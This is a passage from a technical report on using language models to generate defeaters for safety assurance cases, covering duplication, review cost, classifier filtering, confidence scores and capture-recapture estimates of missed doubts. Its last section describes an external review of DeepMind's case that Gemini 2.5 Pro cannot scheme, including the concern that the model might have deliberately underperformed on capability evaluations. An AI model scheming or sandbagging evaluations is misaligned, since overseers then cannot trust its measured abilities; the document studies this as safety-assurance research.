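The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. Suppose unaided engineers find ten serious doubts on average, with a standard deviation of four, and the model raises this to 12. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

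n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4² / 2² ≈ 63

engineers, or nearly 190 in all, which would be hard to recruit in such a specialised field. Each engineer could instead work on three different cases, one under each condition. That would take fewer people, but anyone who has seen a model's list may search differently the next time. A large effect would be much easier to detect. If the model raised the average from ten to 15, about ten engineers per group would be enough.

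## Redundant, trivial and invented defeaters, and attempts to filter them

In the AI-EA study, developers confirmed a quarter of GPT-4's 171 defeaters, and someone had to read all 171 to find them. Poor defeaters fail for different reasons, and spotting each kind takes different knowledge, so a filter that catches one kind may miss the others.

### Five kinds of poor defeater

The table shows one of each kind for the drone's battery claim (all illustrations).

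| Kind | Example | What an engineer must know to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Negated claim | Unless the sUAS does not have enough charge to complete its mission | The claim |
| Doubt that fits any system | Unless the analysis has overlooked something | Nothing |
| Duplicate or special case | But the battery monitor reads 5% too high | That the list already contains "But the battery monitor is out of calibration" |
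| Far-fetched scenario | Unless a solar storm disables the drone's electronics | Roughly how likely it is |
| Invented fact | Unless the heater in the landing gear drains the battery | That the landing gear has no heater |

A negated claim is a valid rebutting defeater under the rules of the notation, but it doesn't indicate where to look for problems. Bloomfield complains that anything might be a defeater, and gives inverted clauses in standards as an example. If a standard requires the operator to inspect the battery every 50 flights, a model can write "Unless the operator has not inspected the battery every 50 flights". A standard with 300 clauses will yield 300 such defeaters, which serve the same purpose as a compliance checklist.

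The next kind of defeater is generic, meaning it would still make sense if the drone were swapped for a dialysis machine. Viger's "unconsidered factor" is generic and useless. "An instrument may give false readings" is also generic, but it leads directly to the calibration doubt. A generic doubt can be a good starting point if the model then attaches it to a particular reading.

It isn't always clear whether a defeater is redundant. Bloomfield had ChatGPT and Gemini Pro look for defeaters in the report of an engineering project called Hardens, then sorted pairs of defeaters into identical, special case and different. Both language models produced the defeater that traceability links might be missing or incorrect, which is a plain duplicate. ChatGPT also produced the defeater that overly abstract models may conceal real defects, and Gemini produced a version about one particular model, written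 in the language Cryptol, that left out timing and hardware failures. Gemini's version is a special case of ChatGPT's, but deleting it as redundant would be a mistake because it's the one an engineer can act on. According to Bloomfield, the language models also missed the key defeater, although they found the class it belonged to.

Whether a scenario is far-fetched depends on the system. An event with a one-in-a-million chance per flight is negligible for a single search drone, but an airline with a million flights a year should expect it about once a year. Intuition is also unreliable, since bird attacks on drones can sound far-fetched to people who haven't flown one.

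Invented facts are the hardest to catch because they read like real ones, and they take time to review even if false doubts are safe errors, as Viger argues. Nobody has published how often each of the five kinds occurs.

### Component failures and hazard analysis

A defeater can have none of the five faults and still be unnecessary, because hazard analysis should already have found it. Graydon and Lehman raise this concern about defeaters that are really component failures. They also ask whether searching for defeaters is as cost-effective as whatever it replaces.

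Hazard analysis already produces long lists of failures. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from MIT, engineers consider four ways each control action could fail, then look for possible causes of each failure. For example, the drone's software might not send the command to land, or might send it over deep water, send it too late or cancel it halfway down. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a small system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios that lead to them. A model that proposes another 40 component failures will probably repeat many of these. The same paper suggests using language models for part of the STPA work, so a company that used them for both STPA and defeaters might pay engineers to review the same failures twice.

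However, an assurance case must still show that somebody dealt with each failure. The hazard analysis may list a short circuit and the fuse that protects against it, while the argument for the battery claim mentions neither. The defeater is then a fair criticism of the argument, and the engineer answers it by citing the fuse's test record. Gohar and colleagues similarly distinguish fault tree analysis, which identifies events that can contribute to hazards, from defeaters, which target weaknesses in the argument.

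One defeater card concerns a drone that detects other aircraft by combining radar, optical sensors and the position signals that aircraft broadcast. The argument assumes that this combination provides redundancy, but when individual sensors are badly calibrated, combining them amplifies the errors they share. A failure analysis could list every sensor without anyone questioning that assumption.

The reply works for that defeater but is weaker for the short circuit, because a simple program can compare the hazard list with the assurance case and report every entry that no node cites. A component failure suggested by a language model is therefore worth an engineer's time mainly when it is missing from the hazard list. Evaluators could measure how often this happens by checking every accepted defeater against the project's hazard analysis, but none of the studies of generated defeaters reports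 doing so.

### The cost of reading the list

If a share p of the generated defeaters is valid, an engineer reads 1/p of them for each valid one. With the 25% that Viger and colleagues report, that is four. Duplicates raise the number. If only a share u of the valid defeaters are distinct, then

defeaters read per distinct valid doubt = 1 / (p × u)

If the 43 confirmed defeaters in the AI-EA study contained only 30 different doubts, the engineer would have read 5.7 defeaters (171 / 30) for each doubt. If the team had already thought of half of those doubts, the engineer would have read 11.4 defeaters for each new one.

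Review time rises more slowly than this, because an engineer who recognises a duplicate can dismiss it in seconds. If a fresh defeater takes three minutes to judge and one in four is valid, finding each valid doubt takes 12 minutes when there are no duplicates. If half the list is duplicates and each takes half a minute to dismiss, the engineer also reads four duplicates per distinct valid doubt, which raises the time to 14 minutes. Duplicates do more harm by reducing the number of useful doubts in a list of 171 from 43 to about 21.

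Duplicates that nobody recognises waste much more time. A list of 171 defeaters contains 14,535 pairs, and no one will compare them all. Two engineers who split the list could easily spend an hour each on the same doubt.

### Repetition in model brainstorming

None of the evaluations of generated defeaters reports a duplication rate. The closest evidence comes from researchers who asked models for other kinds of ideas, such as new products.

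Early estimates of repetition differ widely. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) had GPT-4 invent products for college students and estimated that 13.8% of the ideas were repeats. This fell to about 11.7% when the prompt told the model to list short titles first and then make them bolder and more different, but the advantage disappeared after about 750 to 800 ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), only 200 of 4,000 research ideas (5%) on a topic were distinct. That study discarded an idea if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8, so the chance of an accidental match grew with the number of earlier ideas.

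In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) asked 99 people to propose ten fitness products each, and had each model do the same in 99 separate sessions. To count distinct concepts, they linked ideas with a similarity above 0.8 and counted each linked group as one concept. The last column of the table applies the formula above, assuming that defeaters repeated as often as the product ideas did and that 25% were valid.

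| Source | Distinct concepts in 990 ideas | With personas and revised titles | Defeaters read per distinct valid doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.8% | 100% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.1% | 100% | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.6% | 100% | 10.9 |
| People | 98.8% | – | 4.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest of the three models, repeated itself the most. The researchers sorted every idea by purpose, psychological need and type of product, using 28 categories in all, so a single idea covers three categories. The first ideas from ten sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol covered 4.2 categories on average, compared with 14.3 for the first ideas from ten people.

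A team that reruns the same prompt a few times will see some repeated ideas, but far fewer than if it reran the prompt a hundred times. In random groups of ten GPT-4o sessions, 86.4% of the 100 ideas were distinct, which would mean reading 4.6 defeaters for each distinct valid doubt.

Changing the prompt can fix most of this, as the third column shows. Deng and colleagues gave each session a different persona, such as an award-winning ink chemist, picked at random from a large collection. They also had the model draft short titles and make them more different from each other before writing out the ideas. With GPT-4o, random personas worked better than personas of famous fitness entrepreneurs. Personas alone made each session more repetitive because the model kept returning to the persona's interests, but revising the titles counteracted this.

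Using several models may not solve the problem, because different models can give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from more than 70 models. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and the average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

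These numbers overstate the convergence. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same prompt typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. In a new set of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. But neither team had a usable set of human answers, and people might choose the river just as often.

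### Do defeaters repeat as much?

Deng and colleagues used the same request for fitness products in every session, whereas a defeater generator receives a different claim or fragment each time, which should reduce repetition. But there are far fewer ways for a battery claim to fail than there are fitness products to invent, and "a sensor may be faulty" fits many nodes in a large case.

Research ideas are a closer comparison. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) gave models a small set of related papers for each idea, much as a defeater generator receives a fragment of an argument. Across model families, the models' ideas still covered a much narrower range than human ones. Each idea could look sound by itself, even though the same kinds of gap recurred across the set. For defeaters, this might mean a list in which every entry concerns overreliance on a different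 component and none gives a reason to doubt a number such as the 80%.

Bloomfield's two lists also overlapped on core risks, including incomplete requirements, compiler errors and human mistakes, but only Gemini's list included doubts about the logic of the assurance case itself.

Common answers are also less of a problem for defeaters than for metaphors, where a common answer such as a river is a cliché. If five models all generate defeaters about the calibration of the battery monitor, that may be because calibration is the most likely fault. The repetition wastes some time but doesn't make the doubt less valid.

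Adding variety could even lower the share of valid defeaters. Deng and colleagues' diversity measures don't show whether an idea is good, and a persona such as an ink chemist may raise original but worthless doubts about a drone. If personas removed every repeat from a list like GPT-4o's but cut the valid share from 25% to 12%, the engineer would still read about eight defeaters for each distinct valid one.

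The 171 AI-EA defeaters are public, so two people could settle much of this in a day or two. They would group the defeaters that raise the same doubt, then count how many of the repeats were among the 43 that developers confirmed.

### A classifier that scores defeaters

Rohlinger and colleagues tried to automate part of the review. Their classifier predicts the scores that reviewers gave GPT-4's defeaters: 0 for missing, 1 for generic and 2 for specific. It works as follows:

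1. BERT, a language model from 2018, converts the text of a defeater into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar wording and meaning tend to get similar numbers.
2. A simple classifier uses these numbers to estimate the probability of each score for the "what" and, separately, for the "why".
3. A pattern search looks for a reference such as "Child Claim 9" in the "where" part. If it finds one, the program links the defeater to that node in the graph of the assurance case. A description without a number gets 0.
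4. The program measures how similar the defeater's embedding is to the linked node, to the text on the path from the top claim down to that node, and to the case as a whole.
5. A second classifier combines the probabilities from step 2 with the link and the three similarities, and gives the final scores for "what" and "why".

In the drone example, a doubt about cold weather that cites IR1 would get a link and would probably be similar to the nodes about the battery. A doubt about the tide could do nearly as well, since it can also cite IR1 and mention the battery, and the program has no information about whether tides affect drones.

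The classifiers learned mostly from defeaters on which the two reviewers had agreed, 32 from the cruise control case and 42 from the collider. The researchers then tested them on 92 defeaters on which the reviewers had disagreed about the "what", the "why" or both. They report an average F1 of 0.84. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here the researchers calculated it for each of the three scores and took an average, weighted by how often each score occurred.

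### Testing the 0.84

The paper describes the 0.84 as a general match against both reviewers and also gives a separate F1 for each. The table shows the classifier version that averaged 0.84.

| Case | Part | General match | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | What | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Cruise control | Why | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Collider | What | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
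| Collider | Why | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Average | | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The general match seems to count a prediction as correct if it matches either reviewer's score. It can't require agreement with both, because their score counts and kappas (between −0.50 and 0.02 on this test set) imply that they agreed on only about 69 of the 184 scores. Neither reviewer gave any zeros for "what" or "why" in the test set, so whenever they disagreed, one had given a 1 and the other a 2. On those roughly 115 scores, the classifier would be wrong only if it answered 0.

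A rule that always answers 2 would therefore match at least one reviewer about 93% of the time. The paper's simplest classifier, a logistic regression, appears to be such a rule. When a classifier gives everything the same score, its weighted precision is the square of its weighted recall, and the logistic regression's figures match this in every row (one has a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.64). Its general F1 still averages 0.83, almost the same as the best model's.

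The separate scores are a better guide, although they slightly understate the classifier's performance. The reviewers disagreed so often that even a perfect compromise could match each of them only about 69% of the time on average. The classifier matches them 56% of the time, and the logistic regression, which apparently always predicts 2, matches them 62% of the time. The classifier does better on F1, which penalises ignoring the rarer scores, with 0.53 against 0.48 for always predicting 2. Neither result shows much ability to tell a generic defeater from a specific one.

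Rohlinger and colleagues also report that the classifier improved on the reviewers' agreement by about 40%. In the cruise control case, kappa for the "why" was −0.50 between the two reviewers, and −0.09 and 0.10 between the classifier and each reviewer. Random scores would produce the same improvement, since their kappa with any reviewer is about zero. The exception is the "what" in the same case, where the classifier's kappa with each reviewer was 0.34.

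Used as a filter, this classifier would remove few defeaters. It gave a score of 2 to 92% of the "what" and "why" parts, while the reviewers gave that score to 55% and 68% respectively. Discarding every defeater with a lower score on either part would therefore remove at most 15 of the 92 defeaters. Even perfect predictions would leave many concrete defeaters that the developers did not confirm.

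The idea deserves a better test. The researchers could hold back for testing some of the defeaters on which the reviewers agreed, since these have a clear right answer, and train a second version on the developers' confirmations. A modern language model would also be a more natural choice than BERT, because it could read the design documents and check whether the landing gear has a heater.

### Unusual wording and new doubts

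Rohlinger and colleagues also define a measure of novelty, but report no results for it. They treat a defeater as more novel when its minimum similarity to a set of reference defeaters is lower.

Taken literally, this definition is flawed, because the minimum is the similarity to the least similar reference defeater. An exact copy of the calibration doubt would count as novel as long as the list also contained something unrelated, such as the attacking birds. The measure should use the maximum, which is the similarity to the closest match. This may be only a wording mistake.

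Embeddings respond to wording as well as meaning, and using the maximum wouldn't change that. Deng and colleagues found a similarity of only 0.37 between two people's suggestions to eat more fruit. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because the model had described both with sensors, tracking and an app. Generated defeaters also tend to share a style. "Unless the battery monitor reads too high" and "Unless the battery monitor reads too low" differ by one word, but the first could bring the drone down in the lake and the second would only cut its mission short.

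A similarity filter can therefore delete good doubts. Suppose a claim already has ten defeaters, and an eleventh raises a new doubt. If each comparison had a 20% chance of exceeding 0.8, as in the lower of Schaeffer and colleagues' two estimates, and the comparisons were independent, the filter would delete the new doubt 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Real comparisons aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but still too high for a safety tool.

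Sorting defeaters by content seems safer. Deng and colleagues did this with categories of products, and two language models assigned the same category 77% of the time (a kappa of 0.70). For defeaters, the categories could be the node under attack, the kind of defeater and the cause. "But the monitor is out of calibration" would be filed under node E1, with undermining as the kind and instrument error as the cause. An engineer could then compare it with the few others in that group instead of the whole list. The York method's output format already includes the node and the kind.

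### Defeater Cards as a filter

Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for documenting defeaters, and made them the fields of their Defeater Cards. Four of the criteria are especially useful against poor defeaters: a rationale, a scope (the component and the operating conditions), a severity with a likelihood, and a source.

Negated claims and doubts that fit any system fail, like other vague defeaters, because they lack a specific trigger or component. Estimating the likelihood should show that the solar storm is too improbable to matter, and looking up the heater's part number may show the engineer that the landing gear has no heater. Duplicates are harder to catch because each card describes a single defeater, but two cards with the same node, component and trigger would be easy to spot in a sorted list.

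The card for the drone's combined sensors illustrates the level of detail the team has in mind. The problem appeared in 15 of 100 test missions, in mixed visibility such as glare near the horizon. In two of eight test flights, the drone took evasive action more than 1.5 seconds late. The card lists simulated trials and real flight data as its sources. No language model could supply such facts from a claim alone, so a generated defeater would usually start with most of these fields empty.

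It would be safer for an engineer to fill in at least the component and the trigger from the design documents than to have the model do it. A model that can invent a heater can also invent its part number, a trigger and a moderate severity. The finished card would look more convincing than the original sentence, even though filling it in does not check whether the entries are true.

If a card takes half an hour to complete, the full AI-EA list would take more than 85 hours, compared with about 22 for the confirmed defeaters alone. A team could first ask for just the node, component and trigger, then complete the rest of the card only for defeaters that pass.

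The team's two worked examples came from flight tests and laboratory experiments on molecular circuits rather than from a language model, so in both cases someone had already observed the problem. Nobody has yet tested whether cards help engineers reject more poor generated defeaters, whether two engineers would reject the same ones, or how many valid doubts a busy team would drop because the form was too long.

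## Judging when enough defeaters have been considered

After sorting the good defeaters from the bad, a team still has to decide when to stop looking for more. People searching without a language model usually stopped when they ran out of ideas. Teams that use one lose that rough signal, because the model will produce ten more objections whenever they ask.

### Counting the removed doubts

In eliminative argumentation, Goodenough and colleagues write confidence in a claim as i|n, read as "i out of n", where n is the number of defeaters an analyst has identified and i is the number the analyst has removed. They call this a Baconian probability, after the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's work on Bacon's method. A score of 0|n means that the analyst has not yet removed any defeaters, not that the claim is false. A score of n|n means that no identified defeater remains.

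Despite the name, the score has little to do with how likely the claim is to be true. In a 2012 report, Goodenough and colleagues consider a program with four blocks of code and look for errors so gross that any test running the block would expose them. One test runs three of the blocks without failing, so the score for "no block contains such an error" goes from 0|4 to 3|4. If each block had a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing such an error before the test, the test would raise the probability that the program has none only from 0.996 to 0.999.

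The score also depends on how the analyst divides up the doubts. The same program has two routes through it, and the test follows one, so an analyst who counts routes instead of blocks gets 1|2. Either way, one doubt is left. The researchers therefore warn against comparing the scores of different arguments. They also warn against simplifying 2|4 to 1|2, which would make two open doubts look like one.

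Combining scores also takes care, because a doubt that affects two branches should count only once. If one branch of the drone's case scores 3|4 and another scores 4|5, the total is 7|9 when they share no doubts, but only 4|5 when every doubt in the smaller branch also appears in the larger one. An analyst then has to add any doubts about the step that joins the branches.

Goodenough and colleagues give their keypad example a score of 4|6, meaning that four of six doubts have been eliminated. They call the denominator "not so interesting" and care more about the two remaining doubts, because somebody has to decide whether those are worth more work.

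### Twenty easy doubts

Suppose the drone's operator has identified ten defeaters and removed eight, for a score of 8|10. The two that remain are serious. A failed component could drain the battery (R1), and 80% charge may not be enough in freezing weather (UC1). The operator then asks a model for more defeaters and gets 20 about tides, solar storms and the like, which an engineer dismisses in an afternoon. The score is now 28|30. Anyone who reads it as a percentage will think confidence has risen from 80% to 93%, but the drone could still come down in the lake for the same two reasons.

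More elaborate mathematics doesn't solve this problem. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, reviews a proposal by Duan and colleagues to turn the score into a beta distribution, a curve that statisticians often use for uncertain proportions. The proposal measures uncertainty as the distance between the curve's two inflection points. With i doubts removed and r remaining, this is

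uncertainty = 2 / (i + r − 2) × √((i − 1)(r − 1) / (i + r − 3))

The result is 0.25 for 8|10 and 0.07 for 28|30, so the 20 easy doubts would reduce the measured uncertainty by more than two thirds.

A good search can lower the score. If the model had instead raised three serious doubts that nobody could answer yet, the score would have fallen from 8|10 to 8|13, even though the operator would understand the drone better. A manager who watches the score therefore encourages defeater hacking.

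According to Graydon, the inventors of the score assumed that developers would not pad their cases with low-impact defeaters, just as they would not list absurdly unlikely hazards to look thorough. That assumption was more reasonable in 2013, when a person had to think of every defeater and write it down. Today a conscientious engineer can pad a case unintentionally by recording and answering everything a model suggests.

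Graydon gives an example that doesn't involve a language model. A software test report supports a claim, and an analyst thinks of two doubts: the testers may have used the wrong version of the software, and a random memory fault may have corrupted the report while someone was typing it. Each counts as one defeater, although almost nobody would worry about the memory fault.

In Cohen's original system, padding would achieve nothing. Scientists in a field draw up a list of tests, starting with those most likely to expose a false hypothesis, and each test includes all the earlier ones. A hypothesis gets the rank of the last test it passes. For instrument readings such as the drone's, the list might begin with whether the reading comes from the right drone, whether the instrument is calibrated and whether the conditions match the mission. A reading that passes the first two tests but fails the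 third because of cold weather has rank 2, however many remote doubts further down the list it would survive.

Cohen's ranks, however, can only compare arguments of the same type, and people have to agree on the list beforehand. A fixed list would also leave out doubts specific to one drone. Graydon didn't rule out the simpler count, but knew of no study showing that its benefits outweigh the harm from misleading scores. He recommended giving the count another name.

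Listing the open doubts by name avoids most of these problems. A manager learns more from "R1 and UC1 are open" than from either 8|10 or 28|30. But neither the list nor the score covers doubts that nobody has thought of. Since there are always more doubts to find, Goodenough and colleagues suggest finding as many as is "reasonable and practicable", which leaves the team to decide how many that is.

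### Indefeasibility

Assurance 2.0 sets a stricter standard. Bloomfield and colleagues call an argument valid if its parts fit together and every claim has support, and sound if people also judge that every step holds. A sound argument is indefeasibly sound if no credible new information would change that judgement. They take the term from epistemology.

Easy doubts can't make a case look better under this standard. If the operator answers 20 of them, R1 and UC1 are still active and the case is still open. Each unanswered easy doubt also keeps the case open until somebody deals with it, so a long list from a model can't make the work end sooner and may delay it.

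It is hard to know when a case has met the standard, because a single overlooked doubt can mean that it hasn't, and even a long search that finds nothing may have missed one. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that a judgement of indefeasibility may rest on a hazard analysis, which nobody can declare perfect, so they also attach probabilities to a finished case. By default, the doubt in a claim is the sum of the doubts in the claims that support it. If the operator is 98% confident in each of the drone's three claims about take-off charge, power consumption and reserve, confidence in the battery claim is 94%.

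That figure assumes that the three claims are enough. The method states this assumption as a separate claim, called a sideclaim, and somebody has to estimate confidence in it too. The natural way to make that estimate is to search for missing doubts, so the probability depends on the same decision about how long to search. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, use probability as only one of four approaches to indefeasible confidence, alongside logical soundness, critical debate and examination of residual risks.

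### Bloomfield's fish-tagging experiment

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake without catching them all. They tag the fish from one catch, release them, and count how many tagged fish turn up in the next catch. If most of the second catch has tags, there are probably few other fish in the lake.

In 2025 Bloomfield tried this on the defeaters that ChatGPT and Gemini Pro had listed for the Hardens report, after removing all those about security or about the assurance case itself. The two lists served as the two catches, and a defeater that appeared on both counted as a tagged fish. The formula gave an estimate of about 70 defeaters in all from an overall list of 40, and about 30 from a "top 20".

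At face value, the two models had found 57% of all the defeaters and two thirds of the important ones. Bloomfield labelled the exercise speculation and the figures "Not meaningful", although they suggested a possible approach. The formula also could not have shown that both models had missed the key defeater, because it estimates only how many defeaters are missing, not what they are or how serious.

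The formula is easy to derive. Suppose there are N defeaters in all, the first model finds n₁ of them, the second finds n₂, and m are on both lists. If the second model is equally likely to find any defeater, its share of the first model's list should be about the same as its share of all defeaters:

m / n₁ ≈ n₂ / N

so that

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

The slides don't say how long the two lists are or how many defeaters they share, but invented numbers can produce a similar result. If one model lists 24 defeaters, the other lists 25, and nine are on both lists, there are 40 different defeaters. The estimated total is 24 × 25 / 9, or about 67, which would leave about 27 unfound.

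Even if the assumption were exactly right, 40 defeaters are too few for a precise answer. With a standard correction for small samples, the estimated total is 64, with a 95% confidence interval from about 41 to 87, so the models may have found almost all of the defeaters or less than half.

Bloomfield's decision to remove some defeaters probably affected the estimate too. Removing them was reasonable, because Gemini had understood the task more broadly and the method requires both lists to sample the same set of possible defeaters, but it can also hide a gap in the first list. If the second list in the invented example had contained another eight defeaters of a kind that the first model never considered, the estimate would have been 88, and removing them would have lowered it to 67.

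Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the 1990s to estimate how many faults inspectors missed in a design or a program. Several inspectors read the document separately, and the estimate is based on how much their lists of faults overlap. Researchers can test the estimates by planting a known number of faults in the document beforehand. The method is harder to apply to defeaters, because people often disagree about whether a defeater is valid and whether two of them are the same.

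### Doubts that both models miss

The formula's biggest weakness is the assumption that all defeaters are equally easy to find. Suppose the drone's case has 100 real defeaters, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. Each model has a 50% chance of finding any given easy one, but only a 2% chance of finding any given hard one.

On average, each model finds 25 easy doubts and one hard one, or 26 in all. The expected number on both lists is

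50 × 0.5² + 50 × 0.02² = 12.52

and the estimate is 26² / 12.52, or about 54. The combined list has about 39 doubts, so the team would think that it was missing about 15 when it was really missing about 60. The formula has roughly counted the easy doubts and overlooked the rest.

More generally, if both models find the same doubts easy, the estimate is about

N / (1 + c²)

where c is the standard deviation of the chances of finding each doubt, divided by their average. Here the average is 0.26 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so c² is 0.85 and the estimate is 100 / 1.85, again about 54. It is correct only if c is zero.

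In this example, neither model copied from the other and luck affected each separately, but the estimate was still unreliable because the same doubts were easy for both models to find. Running the models in separate sessions therefore doesn't solve the problem.

More models of the same kind would help little. Statisticians have extended the formula to several samples by comparing the number of items found once with the number found twice. When the same doubts are easy for all five models to generate, this method gives an estimate of about 57.

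Bloomfield also warns that the two lists are not independent samples because the models' training data have common problems. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, which contains many warnings about badly calibrated instruments but very few about searching a lake in January on 80% charge. If only the operator's pilots have noticed that the battery drops suddenly in the cold, that fact won't be in any model's training data. The models will also all miss a contradiction between the flight logs and the claim if the prompt leaves out the logs.

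The estimate can also be too high. Suppose the first model finds the first 50 doubts easy and the second model finds the other 50 easy, with the same chances as before. Each still finds 26, but on average only one doubt is on both lists, and the estimate is 676. An engineer and a model may be a little like this pair, since the practitioners who used AI-EA contributed doubts that the model had missed, and the model contributed doubts that they had missed. A team can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low unless it knows whether the two searchers tend to find the same doubts easy.

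Invalid defeaters usually make the estimate too high, because two models are unlikely to make the same mistake, such as inventing a heater in the landing gear. If eight of the unmatched defeaters on each list in the earlier example were invalid, removing them would leave lists of 16 and 17 with the same nine matches. The estimate would drop from 67 to about 30, so engineers need to check that the defeaters are valid before anyone calculates the overlap.

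### What counts as a match

Whoever compares the lists has to decide when two defeaters count as the same. The table shows how much this decision can change the estimate for the invented lists of 24 and 25 defeaters.

| What counts as a match | Matches | Different defeaters found | Estimated total | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same doubt with the same details | 5 | 44 | 120 | 37% |
| The same doubt, even if some details differ | 9 | 40 | 67 | 60% |
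| Also a doubt and a special case of it | 15 | 34 | 40 | 85% |

The team has barely started under the strictest rule but has nearly finished under the loosest. The two language models' defeaters about over-abstract models would count as a match only in the last row. The slides don't specify which rule produced the estimates of 70 and 30.

Whether one pair counts as a match can noticeably change the estimate. In the middle row, one fewer match would raise it to 75, and one more would lower it to 60. Bloomfield treats the two defeaters about traceability links as identical, but also lists traceability gaps among the differences between ChatGPT's list and Gemini's.

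Bloomfield concluded that the prompts should be organised as a tree or by class of defeater. This would make the lists easier to match, since it is clear whether an entry like "instrument error at node E1" appears on both. But the estimate would then apply to classes instead of individual doubts. A comparison by class would even have counted Bloomfield's key defeater as found.

### When another prompt finds nothing new

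A team could keep rerunning the model until it finds no valid new defeaters, instead of using the formula. The table shows what would happen on average with the same 100 doubts, 50 easy and 50 hard.

| Run | New valid doubts in this run | Found so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 74.0 |
| 2 | 13.5 | 39.5 | 60.5 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 53.2 | 46.8 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 59.1 | 40.9 |
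| 20 | 0.7 | 66.6 | 33.4 |

The number of new doubts per run falls quickly at first because the easy ones run out. By the tenth run, there is about a 41% chance that the model finds nothing new, even though about 41 doubts are still missing. If a quarter of the model's defeaters are valid, an engineer reviewing that run has to look through about 104 of them, mostly repeats, to find an average of less than one new doubt.

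The rule works worst when the model cannot find the hard doubts at all, for example because the prompt leaves out the documents they depend on. The tenth run then has about a 95% chance of finding nothing new, even though all 50 hard doubts are still missing. The search looks more complete than before, but the list is worse.

A run that produces no new defeaters suggests that more runs with the same model, prompt and documents would add little, which is a good reason to stop. The team has probably recorded most of the doubts that the model can find easily. But the result is much weaker evidence that few doubts about the case remain. To conclude that, the team would also need to know how well the model finds the harder kinds.

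The operator could partly estimate how many defeaters the model misses by testing it on known flaws. The operator could take ten real doubts that earlier reviewers raised about unpublished cases, build the same flaws into a test case, and count how many the model finds. If the model missed four, its failure to find new defeaters in the real case would be weak evidence that few remain. Even if it found all ten, its true miss rate could be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The estimate also assumes that the planted flaws are as hard to find as the unknown ones, which nobody can check.

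When a run finds no new defeaters, changing the inputs or the method makes more sense than repeating the prompt. Adding the flight logs takes little effort, and if the next run raises three serious doubts, the earlier run missed them because the model lacked information. The team could also try another model or a persona, and then ask people with different knowledge, such as the pilots or the workshop staff. CERN's experts raised a new doubt about the collider even though nine engineers had already written and reviewed the case.

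The team should also consider how serious the new doubts are. One new doubt like the one about cold weather is a good reason to try at least one more kind of search, even though fifteen new doubts about tides and solar storms would not be.

### A review of every element in DeepMind's case

Another approach is to stop once somebody has questioned every element of the case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) used this approach as one step in reviewing a safety case that Google DeepMind published for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argues that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. One branch of the argument is that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of its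 own circumstances. The other is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Two of the six reviewers took one branch each and checked the logic of every element. They recorded their doubts as defeaters, then criticised each other's work. A search like this ends when every element has been checked, and it is easy to see which ones remain. It would also suit a language model, because each new element directs the model to a different question and makes it harder to keep returning to calibration. But one check may not reveal everything wrong with an element, so a complete pass is better treated as a minimum than as proof that the search is finished.

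The other limitation is that reviewers can only question elements that are in the case. Several of the team's concerns were about things that were missing. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or made clear whether the system included tools and long-term memory. It also had not said whether "internal deployment" covered all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. Similarly, a reviewer could question every node about the drone's battery without noticing that the case contains no claim about the pilot's training.

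Barrett and colleagues looked for such gaps by comparing the case with established practice in other safety-critical industries and by independently working out how the model could cause harm. They also looked for real events that contradict DeepMind's claims, such as the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind uses this claim to argue that an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so.

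The reviewers give two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The CrowdStrike example is stronger, because Knight Capital's losses fall short of the reviewers' $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. Both events were accidents, but a saboteur would not need much stealth if ordinary checks let changes like these through.

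These counterexamples came from a search outside the diagram, which is a good reason to combine the pass through every element with other methods. The team also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that parts of DeepMind's case do not justify deployment. In one, the team argues that the evaluations cannot show that the model lacks the dangerous abilities, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out that the model deliberately did badly on them. A team using a language model could also ask it for the best argument against flying the drone, which might connect doubts that look minor in a list.

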